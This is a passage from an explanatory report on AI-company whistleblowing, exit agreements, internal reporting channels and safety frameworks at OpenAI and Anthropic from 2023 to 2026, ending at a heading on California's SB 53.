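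The best evidence about the directors' reasons came out much later, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had put it into a 52-page document at the board's request. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said Altman told different people opposite things. Altman disputed the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and told the court he was honest and trustworthy.

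Most of this concerns management, but it touched on safety because it raised the question of whether directors could believe what the chief executive told them. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not know how well those processes worked. She also said that he lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, as Fortune (2024) reported. McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board really oversaw the for-profit company while the stakes for safety were rising, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

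One item in Sutskever's document concerned a safety check on GPT-4 Turbo. He accused Altman of misleading Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought of a review by the company's deployment safety board, which examined new models before release. Under questioning in 2025, Sutskever said he had heard this from Murati, had never asked Kwon about it, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He still considered second-hand knowledge useful as "an invitation for further investigation". As far as he knew, no director had spoken to the other people his document named as witnesses.

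OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to reply.

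The finding about product safety is narrower than Toner's criticism, though people often quote it as if it refuted her. The directors did not dismiss Altman because a product was dangerous, but if they could not rely on his reports, they may have lost the ability to tell whether one was. Toner and McCauley made this point in a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024), saying they had told the investigators that deception and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable.

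OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers treated particular allegations. The criticism of the old board's haste is still convincing, because Sutskever's own testimony supports it. The directors acted on a serious warning from one of the company's most senior scientists before they had properly assessed it. A jury sided with OpenAI against Musk in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026). The case was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his directors.

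### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. According to early press reports, OpenAI had accused him of leaking information.

Aschenbrenner gave his account in a podcast interview that June. In 2023 he had written an internal memo in which he called OpenAI's protection against theft by foreign governments badly inadequate. He showed it to colleagues and managers, and after a serious security incident he also sent it to some directors. He says the personnel department then gave him a formal warning for going to the board. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about preparations for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. When he asked what in it was confidential,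 OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also says the company told him the security memo was why it dismissed him rather than just warning him again.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. She disputed his description of OpenAI's security and said the company had dealt with a 2023 break-in and told the board about it before he joined. The newspaper had found that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and that OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the police.

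OpenAI and Aschenbrenner agree that he sent a document outside the company, but disagree about whether it was sensitive and why the penalty was dismissal. His personnel file might explain the dismissal, as might a comparison with how OpenAI treated other researchers who had asked outsiders for comments, which Aschenbrenner says was normal. Nobody independent has published either. A similar dispute arose when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in late 2026.

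### Jan Leike and the 20% pledge

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. The company said it had no way to control a superintelligent AI and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means the specialised chips, and time on them, that researchers need to train and test large models.

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. On 17 May Leike explained his departure on X, writing that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had struggled for compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He told the colleagues who remained that he was counting on them to change the culture (quoted in Goldman, 2024). OpenAI dissolved his team the same week and moved its roughly 25 members to other groups.

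Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to the promised share. Researchers could ask for extra chips between OpenAI's quarterly reviews of its compute budget, but managers routinely turned the team down. Five of the six said this grew worse after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with the influence to win such arguments. The sixth said the shortage had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

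Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one reads the promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and listed several possibilities. The team existed for about ten and a half months after the announcement. If the compute due in each year is spread evenly over that year, the amounts owed by then differ enormously:

| Reading of the pledge | Share of the July 2023 compute due by mid-May 2024 |
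|---|---|
| 20% in every one of the four years | about 17% |
| 20% in total, in four equal parts | about 4% |
| 20% in total, with 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth | about 1% to 2% |

If the team got "far less" than 20%, OpenAI did not meet the pledge on the first reading, though on the last reading it might not even have been late. The pledge also covered only compute secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. After a tenfold expansion, it would be 2%.

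In August 2024, after five senators had asked whether OpenAI would honour the commitment, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. The original announcement, in July 2023, had assigned the compute to controlling superintelligence. Under the new wording, OpenAI could also count work on stopping a chatbot from giving offensive answers, which would not have helped Leike's team. OpenAI may have had good reasons to spend its safety budget more broadly, but it described the new commitment as the one it had already made.

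Altman and Brockman answered Leike publicly within days. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and described an approach based more on rigorous testing of models in development than on theories about future ones. This addressed part of the disagreement. Leike had also complained about his team's compute, but they gave no figures for it, although OpenAI had the records.

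There is a respectable case for the reorganisation itself. OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division instead of keeping them in a separate team. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took the argument seriously but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may learn about its problems earlier, but they may also find it harder to keep their budget from being spent on a launch.

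In August, Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI, among them the co-founder John Schulman, and interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had gone. Not all of them left in protest. Schulman, who went to Anthropic, wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for safety research at OpenAI, and Sutskever later testified that he had a big new idea that suited a new company better. A count of departures therefore overstates how many people left because they thought OpenAI unsafe, although until May 2024 the company's exit agreements gave anyone who left in protest a strong reason to keep quiet.

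### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Employees earned, or "vested", these units by staying for a set time, after which the units were supposed to belong to them. Holders could not sell them on an open market, only when OpenAI arranged a sale.

On 17 May 2024, the day of Leike's statement, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* what happened to those units when somebody left. The programmer Simon Willison has reproduced the central passage, and a second article by Piper, with documents, came out a few days later. The terms worked together:

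- **Release of claims.** Leavers gave up legal claims against OpenAI. A termination letter told them to sign the release within 60 days in order to keep their vested units. In two cases that *Vox* reviewed, the papers OpenAI sent expired after seven days, which is little time to find a lawyer and decide about millions of dollars.
- **Non-disparagement.** They promised never to criticise OpenAI, for the rest of their lives. A true criticism would have broken the promise as surely as a false one.
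- **Secrecy.** They could not disclose confidential information, and they could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed.
- **Forfeiture.** Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all of their vested units.
- **Control over sales.** The documents also let OpenAI exclude former employees from the occasions on which they could sell. A leaver who kept the units might therefore still be unable to turn them into money.

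Companies often ask departing staff not to criticise them, usually in return for severance pay. OpenAI asked its departing staff to promise this for life but offered no new money. Those who signed could keep the equity they had already earned.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He said he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders to handle human-level AI responsibly, and he wanted to be free to say so. When he made the decision, he had good reason to think he would lose his units, which he estimated were about 85% of his family's wealth. *The New York Times* reported their value as roughly $1.7 million.

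Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so if people refused to sign, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* alongside both *Vox* stories. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Kwon, by then the company's chief strategy officer, said that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that the delay was his fault.

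Piper's second article made the claim of ignorance harder to accept. Kwon had signed a termination letter that stated the condition plainly. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the units, which gave OpenAI wide power to cancel them. His signature does not prove that he knew, since executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every page. But personnel staff were telling departing employees in writing that refusing to sign could affect their equity, and at least some senior managers must have known why. Nobody has contradicted Altman's statement that OpenAI never cancelled any vested units. That matters less than it seems to, because people who believe a threat may stay quiet even if it is never carried out.

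On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed. Kokotajlo therefore kept his. OpenAI also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee. It would not enforce promises not to recruit former colleagues. Ordinary confidentiality obligations remained, so people released from non-disparagement clauses could call a safety test inadequate but could not publish its results.

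The agreements also made former employees' silence misleading to the public. Before May 2024, outsiders did not know that former OpenAI staff had signed them, because the agreements forbade staff to mention them. A journalist who called ten former employees and heard no criticism would not have known that the agreements might have kept them from criticizing the company.

### The Right to Warn letter

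Thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had worked at Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees, so Nanda was the only current employee of any of the three companies to sign openly. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reported that Hinton and two other prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

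The signatories argued that AI companies know much more about the risks of their systems than they have to tell anyone. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, they said, because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers they had in mind were legal. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
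2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to bring concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let those people raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first.

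Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information. A trade secret is information that would help another organisation copy the system. Confidential information is anything the company has not published, including internal discussions and details of safety measures that give no competitive advantage. For example, an email in which a manager cancels a safety test is confidential but not a trade secret, because it would not help a rival build a model.

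The fourth principle drew the most serious objection. Joshua Achiam, a researcher still at OpenAI, argued publicly that disclosures from frontier developers can be dangerous even when well-intentioned, and that the letter would let safety staff publish confidential material on their own judgment. The signatories had tried to limit this by requiring people to avoid unnecessary disclosure and to try an adequate internal process first. Someone still has to decide whether that process is adequate and whether it has failed. Achiam's worry is justified if the employee decides, while leaving the decision to the company would let it judge its own critics. An independent body could decide instead, but the letter named none, and none had that role in 2024.

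OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and would keep talking to governments and civil society. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline, which its board had announced in March with the results of the WilmerHale review. The hotline was open to employees and contractors, while the letter had asked for a channel that former employees could also use and that would carry concerns outside the company. OpenAI had already, in effect, conceded most of the letter's first principle in its May memo. Google declined to comment to *The New York Times*. No frontier developer publicly adopted all four principles that year.

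Anthropic faced a similar problem a few weeks later, when a post on the forum LessWrong alleged that some of its former staff had signed non-disparagement agreements they could not mention. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, confirmed that some severance agreements had contained such terms and that the wording about secrecy had been unclear. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so and to raise safety concerns, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against them. Available accounts do not suggest that Anthropic had threatened anyone's vested equity. This makes its terms much milder than OpenAI's, though they could still hide from outsiders why a former employee was silent.

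### The complaint to the SEC and the Senate hearing

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* published a letter in which unnamed OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The complaint shifted the dispute from OpenAI's ethical obligations to its legal ones. An SEC rule prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

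The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to waive their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. They wanted the SEC to inspect all of these contracts, fine OpenAI for each unlawful one and tell current and former employees about their rights. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC did not say whether it would investigate the allegations.

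A contract can break the SEC's rule even if it never stopped anyone from reporting. However, the rule covers only violations of securities law. An engineer who thought OpenAI had lied to investors about a model's safety might have been able to use it, but not one who simply thought the model was dangerous.

On 17 September 2024 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard testimony from Toner, Saunders and Mitchell, who had already figured in these disputes, and from David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta. Saunders said that he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about human-level AI, which he thought could arrive in as little as three years. He also testified that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including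 GPT-4.

This claim fits what Aschenbrenner had alleged about security, although the two men had worked on the same team and may have learned some of it from the same colleagues. OpenAI could have checked the claim against its access records. The subcommittee's panel included no company witness, so nobody from OpenAI had to respond under oath.

### Freer to speak, with no right to an answer

By the end of 2024, people leaving OpenAI could criticise it without risking their vested pay, and Anthropic's former staff could say what they had signed. OpenAI changed its terms only after *Vox* published them. According to McCandlish, Anthropic had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, about a month before the LessWrong post. Both companies later wrote fuller policies on how employees could report concerns.

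No American law required a frontier developer to investigate a former employee's safety warning or explain its decision, and the Right to Warn signatories had not asked for such a requirement. Their four principles would have protected people who spoke and given them somewhere to send a concern, but a company could have followed all four without replying to anyone. Leike, for example, could say that his team had lacked compute, but OpenAI did not have to publish the figures.

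## Company reporting channels and safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI published its internal reporting policy in October 2024, five months after *Vox* exposed its exit agreements. The policy was three pages long, and no other frontier developer had made one public. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people who want to raise concerns inside AI companies, has campaigned for the others to publish theirs. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* argues that internal channels have to work because employees naturally try them first, and that outsiders cannot judge a policy unless it is published.

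In December 2025, Anthropic released a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its safety framework. AIWI welcomed it as a partial step in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The following month, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. Drew thought the change could put pressure on other companies (*OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*). According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies.

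### What each company promises

OpenAI's entries in the table come from the policy it adopted on 12 January (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's come mostly from version 3.4 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect in July. xAI described its policy in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. "Not found" means that no public answer turned up, though the company may still have a rule.

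| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | In part: the rules on breaches of its safety framework | No, as of January 2026 | No, as of January 2026 | No, as of January 2026 |
| Who may use it? | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services; former staff only where EU law requires it | Current staff; a route for former staff not found | Not found | Not found | xAI employees only, as of July 2025 |
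| Can people report anonymously? | Yes | Yes | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Who investigates? | Misconduct: usually Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team. Safety concerns: Compliance reviews them with experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive receives the report; investigator not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Does it reach the board? | Sometimes, at the company's discretion | Yes, in quarterly updates, and promptly if Anthropic confirms a breach with a material safety risk | Not found | Not found | Not found |
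| Must the reporter get an answer? | Misconduct: normally an update within 30 days. Safety concerns: notice that the review has ended | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Does the company bar retaliation? | Yes | Yes | Not found | Not found | Not found |

OpenAI mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union, where a whistleblower directive protects them. Someone who left an OpenAI office in Ireland may therefore have a right to use the reporting channel, unlike a former colleague in San Francisco.

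### A skipped test at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Every covered model must go through automated tests before release, so an engineer who discovers days before a launch that nobody ran a required cybersecurity test can point to a specific rule. Staff report the test results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments, which judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

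OpenAI would like a researcher who sees a problem to raise it in ordinary discussion, but she can go to the Compliance department at any time. She can also use the Integrity Line, a reporting system that lets Compliance reply to her without learning who she is.

The next step depends on how Compliance classifies the report. OpenAI lists a breach of the Preparedness Framework as an example of an "AI Safety Concern", but intentional violations of its policies on AI testing as misconduct. In a misconduct case, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days. If Compliance treats the report as a safety concern, it asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review, which it says is not a formal investigation.

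The engineer probably doesn't know whether somebody skipped the test on purpose. She could find out from an investigation, but she may need evidence of intent to get one.

OpenAI says it uses the lighter process because safety concerns take a lot of context to evaluate and people can disagree about them in good faith. That makes sense for a dispute about how dangerous a model is, but whether a test took place is a question of fact that should be possible to settle by checking the logs. OpenAI also promised in the Preparedness Framework to "track and appropriately investigate" reports of noncompliance, which is hard to reconcile with a review that it does not consider an investigation.

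Compliance has no stated power to hold the launch. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for the missing test or recommend stronger safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Compliance may pass the engineer's report to any of these people, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI has no published rule that delays a release while Compliance reviews a concern. Even if Compliance handled her report as misconduct, customers could be using the model almost four weeks before her update was due.

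OpenAI gives other people some chance of noticing a missing test. Employees can request a summary of a model's test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. For major launches, OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for going ahead, though it may shorten or redact them. A reader who knew which tests OpenAI usually runs might notice that one was missing, but OpenAI does not promise to disclose that an employee had complained about it.

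### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Members of OpenAI's Preparedness team were the people most likely to have noticed a missing test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 2023 gave the team the technical work of evaluating models, monitoring and forecasting risks, and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group.

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and assigned the team's subjects, including biological and cyber risks, to senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" in a statement that The Next Web added to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting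 to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Gulf News' *AI safety debate intensifies as former OpenAI staff calls for stricter oversight* later repeated the claim from another outlet, gave August as the date and left out the denial.

OpenAI and the newspaper agree that the company divided the work by subject, but they disagree about whether it still has a Preparedness team, which may depend on how one defines a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, according to The Next Web. His move fits the newspaper's account better than OpenAI's, although a team can continue under a new leader.

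OpenAI's later publications show that the formal process continued. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported a second such rating in November. The main text of the 2025 framework assigns decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board committee, and gives the Preparedness team no separate vote. The engineer's report would therefore still go through the same offices.

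The change could matter more when Compliance looks for an expert to assess her report. If one person is responsible for cyber risk, Compliance would naturally ask that person, who may also be responsible for the missing test. A central team could more easily have supplied a second specialist who had not worked on the model. However, The Next Web noted that people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, and that specialists who sit with the engineers may find problems sooner. All the subject leaders report to Jain, so she could assign a reviewer from another subject, but OpenAI has not published a rule that requires this.

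The role of the Safety Advisory Group may be changing too. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the whole framework. OpenAI had said in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Two weeks after Constantin's article, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in an announcement that still linked to the 2025 version.

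OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside release. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 framework required staff to send the group a report on every covered model. The new wording could mean that this step is now optional, or it could be loose drafting in a blog post.

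### The same warning at Anthropic

An engineer at Anthropic would first have to show that the test was required. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new risks and the most accurate tests kept changing. It instead asked its staff to make a case that each model was far enough from a dangerous level of capability. Its current policy also leaves the choice of tests largely open.

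She would therefore need a second document, most likely the latest Risk Report, in which Anthropic describes the dangers of its models and its safeguards against them. The company publishes one every three to six months. Suppose the last report listed regular attempts by staff to get past a model's safety filters. Anthropic has promised to keep up the safeguards it describes or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Managers who skipped a round of these attempts would still have kept the promise if they disclosed that in the next report, but she would have a breach to report if they recorded nothing.

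A researcher can send a report, anonymously if she likes, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to an executive who does not work under that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, keep a record and correct any breach it confirms. The board receives a quarterly update on these reports, including those Anthropic could not confirm. This is an advantage over OpenAI's process, because the directors hear of the complaint even if no manager thinks it serious enough to pass on.

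The quarterly update would probably come too late for a launch in four days. Until then, the decision rests largely with the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who approve Risk Reports and the release plans that follow from them. The engineer might therefore be asking the officer to stop a launch the officer has already approved. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring that at least one recipient be a board member when a report concerns the officer's own conduct. If the engineer believes the officer knew about the missing test, she should say so in the report.

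Anthropic must tell the board promptly if it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. It may also tell the public but has not promised to. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but does not judge whether its decisions were good. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report and can compare it with what they have seen. Until July 2026, every employee with regular clearance received that version. Most staff now get a lightly redacted copy because Anthropic considered some of the information too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

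### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic has revised its framework eight times since the first version of September 2023, and a revision can change whether a warning describes a breach. In May 2025, for example, the company excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risks the standard was meant to address. After this change, an engineer's warning that such a colleague could steal a model would no longer have described a failure to meet the standard.

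Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic had committed "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", regardless of what other companies did. The new version separates the safeguards Anthropic expects to implement by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

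The company's argument is about competition. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic accepted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It kept some promises that depend on what its rivals do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
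|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a rival uses a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
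| A careless rival is close behind | No promise to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. It means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI research has sped up dramatically because AI is doing it.

As the last row shows, Anthropic no longer promises to pause when the race is close. That is when such a promise is most useful, because managers are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself how careful its rivals are. If each developer considers the others reckless, all of them can use that as a reason to continue development. Coxon described much the same belief among his former colleagues.

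Anthropic can fairly reply that a company that expects to break a promise under pressure misleads people by leaving it in its policy, and that the new policy requires more openness about the choice. If Anthropic thinks AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk, and it justifies continuing partly by comparing itself with its rivals, it must explain the comparison in a Risk Report. When the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. In April 2026 the company also clarified that it might pause in situations its conditional promises do not cover.

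These approvals make it harder for Anthropic to continue unnoticed, but they don't require it to stop. An employee also has more to prove now. Before February 2026, she could cite the policy as a reason to stop if she showed that the safeguards were inadequate. Under the current version, whether Anthropic has promised to delay also depends on its rivals, and she usually has no inside knowledge of them.

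OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

### How outsiders rate the channels

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks developers about their policies and compares the answers with public documents. *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), from the winter edition, records that OpenAI supplied a public policy, xAI reported a private one, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. Anthropic also reported a private policy but told the institute that it expected to share more soon, and it did so in December. When asked in the summer survey why its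 policy was private, xAI answered that it applied only to xAI employees. This is a weak reason, since OpenAI's policy is also mainly for people who work there and is public.

The Future of Life Institute assesses whether a company's whistleblowing policy is public separately from how good the policy is. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic described in its survey response whom its policy covered, how it kept reports confidential and how it protected people who reported to outsiders. Staff and investors can learn from such answers what a company has committed to do, but the answers are weak evidence of what happens to an actual report, because a company with a good policy may still handle complaints badly.

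AIWI has made the most detailed assessment of a single policy. Its reviewers compared the 2024 version of OpenAI's policy with the EU directive and with best-practice principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. The reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, who led the group that wrote ISO's whistleblowing guideline. AIWI made 13 recommendations and found that the 2026 version had significantly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so AIWI may not have caused the improvement.

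AIWI still found no way for an employee to appeal against an outcome, no figures on how well the system works, and little evidence that Compliance is independent of executives. It also doubted that employees could go to court to enforce OpenAI's promise against retaliation if no law already protected them. It praised the new deadlines for acknowledging and updating reports. But OpenAI placed those deadlines in its section on misconduct, so as written they do not cover a report that Compliance handles as a safety concern.

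AIWI sensibly advises staff to see a lawyer before they raise a serious concern inside the company. It cites a study in which over 90% of corporate retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally, but this figure does not by itself show that internal reporting is riskier. If nine in ten whistleblowers start inside their company, they would account for nine in ten retaliation cases even if reporting to a regulator were just as risky. Comparing the risks would also require data on how many people used each route without facing retaliation.

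On its campaign page, AIWI also reports evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies. This is consistent with the pressures towards silence that other researchers have described, but AIWI gives no percentage or sample size. How AIWI found these employees could also skew the result, because people who contact a whistleblower charity probably trust internal channels less than their colleagues do.

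### Where a former insider fits in

Both frameworks link a company's duties mainly to what its models can do. If a model scores above a preset level on one of OpenAI's automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group has to consider whether the model has crossed a threshold. A warning from a former researcher creates no comparable obligation, even if it is specific and comes from someone who used to run those tests.

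OpenAI's framework may give former employees one way to prompt a review of its safeguards. The company promises that if it finds "reasonable evidence" that the safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review the safeguards. It does not limit who may supply the evidence. However, OpenAI would decide whether the evidence was reasonable and would not have to reply.

In its framework, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage former employees from raising safety concerns in public. But the process for reporting breaches is for current staff. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a form for security flaws and an email address where users can report safety problems, so a former researcher may end up using the same address as customers.

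Former staff can also go to the authorities. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) analyses a proposed federal law that would protect them from retaliation.

David Robinson's case shows how odd it is to leave former staff out of the reporting process. After resigning, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI, whose framework he had helped draft, was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary. A spokesperson rejected his description and said that OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, Gulf News reported. OpenAI may also have examined his criticism internally, but outside the EU its reporting policy did not require it to. If he had sent the same concern to Compliance a day before he left, the company would have had to review it.

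Companies have some reason to treat former staff differently, because their information may be old and strangers could impersonate them. Checking personnel records would expose impostors, and Compliance could ask for a model, a date and the name of a test before spending time on a report. EU law already requires OpenAI to accept some reports from former staff, so opening the channel to all of them would probably take little extra work.

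Until companies do that, a former insider who knows of a specific defect may do best to find a current employee willing to report it. OpenAI forbids retaliation against people who help someone else raise a concern. The employee might also be able to check the logs, and Compliance would have to tell them when its review ended.

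## Whistleblower laws for AI, 2025 to 2026

An employee who looks into a former colleague's warning may find that managers skipped a safety test without breaking any law. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report a suspected violation of a law or regulation. Before 2026, no state or federal statute required a frontier developer to test whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon. Section 1102.5 therefore did not clearly protect a researcher from dismissal if she reported that her company had skipped such a test. The Right to Warn signatories had pointed out this gap in 2024.

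A legislature can fix this by protecting people who report serious dangers, even legal ones, or by making the dangerous conduct illegal so that the older statutes apply, and California did some of each.

### California's SB 53

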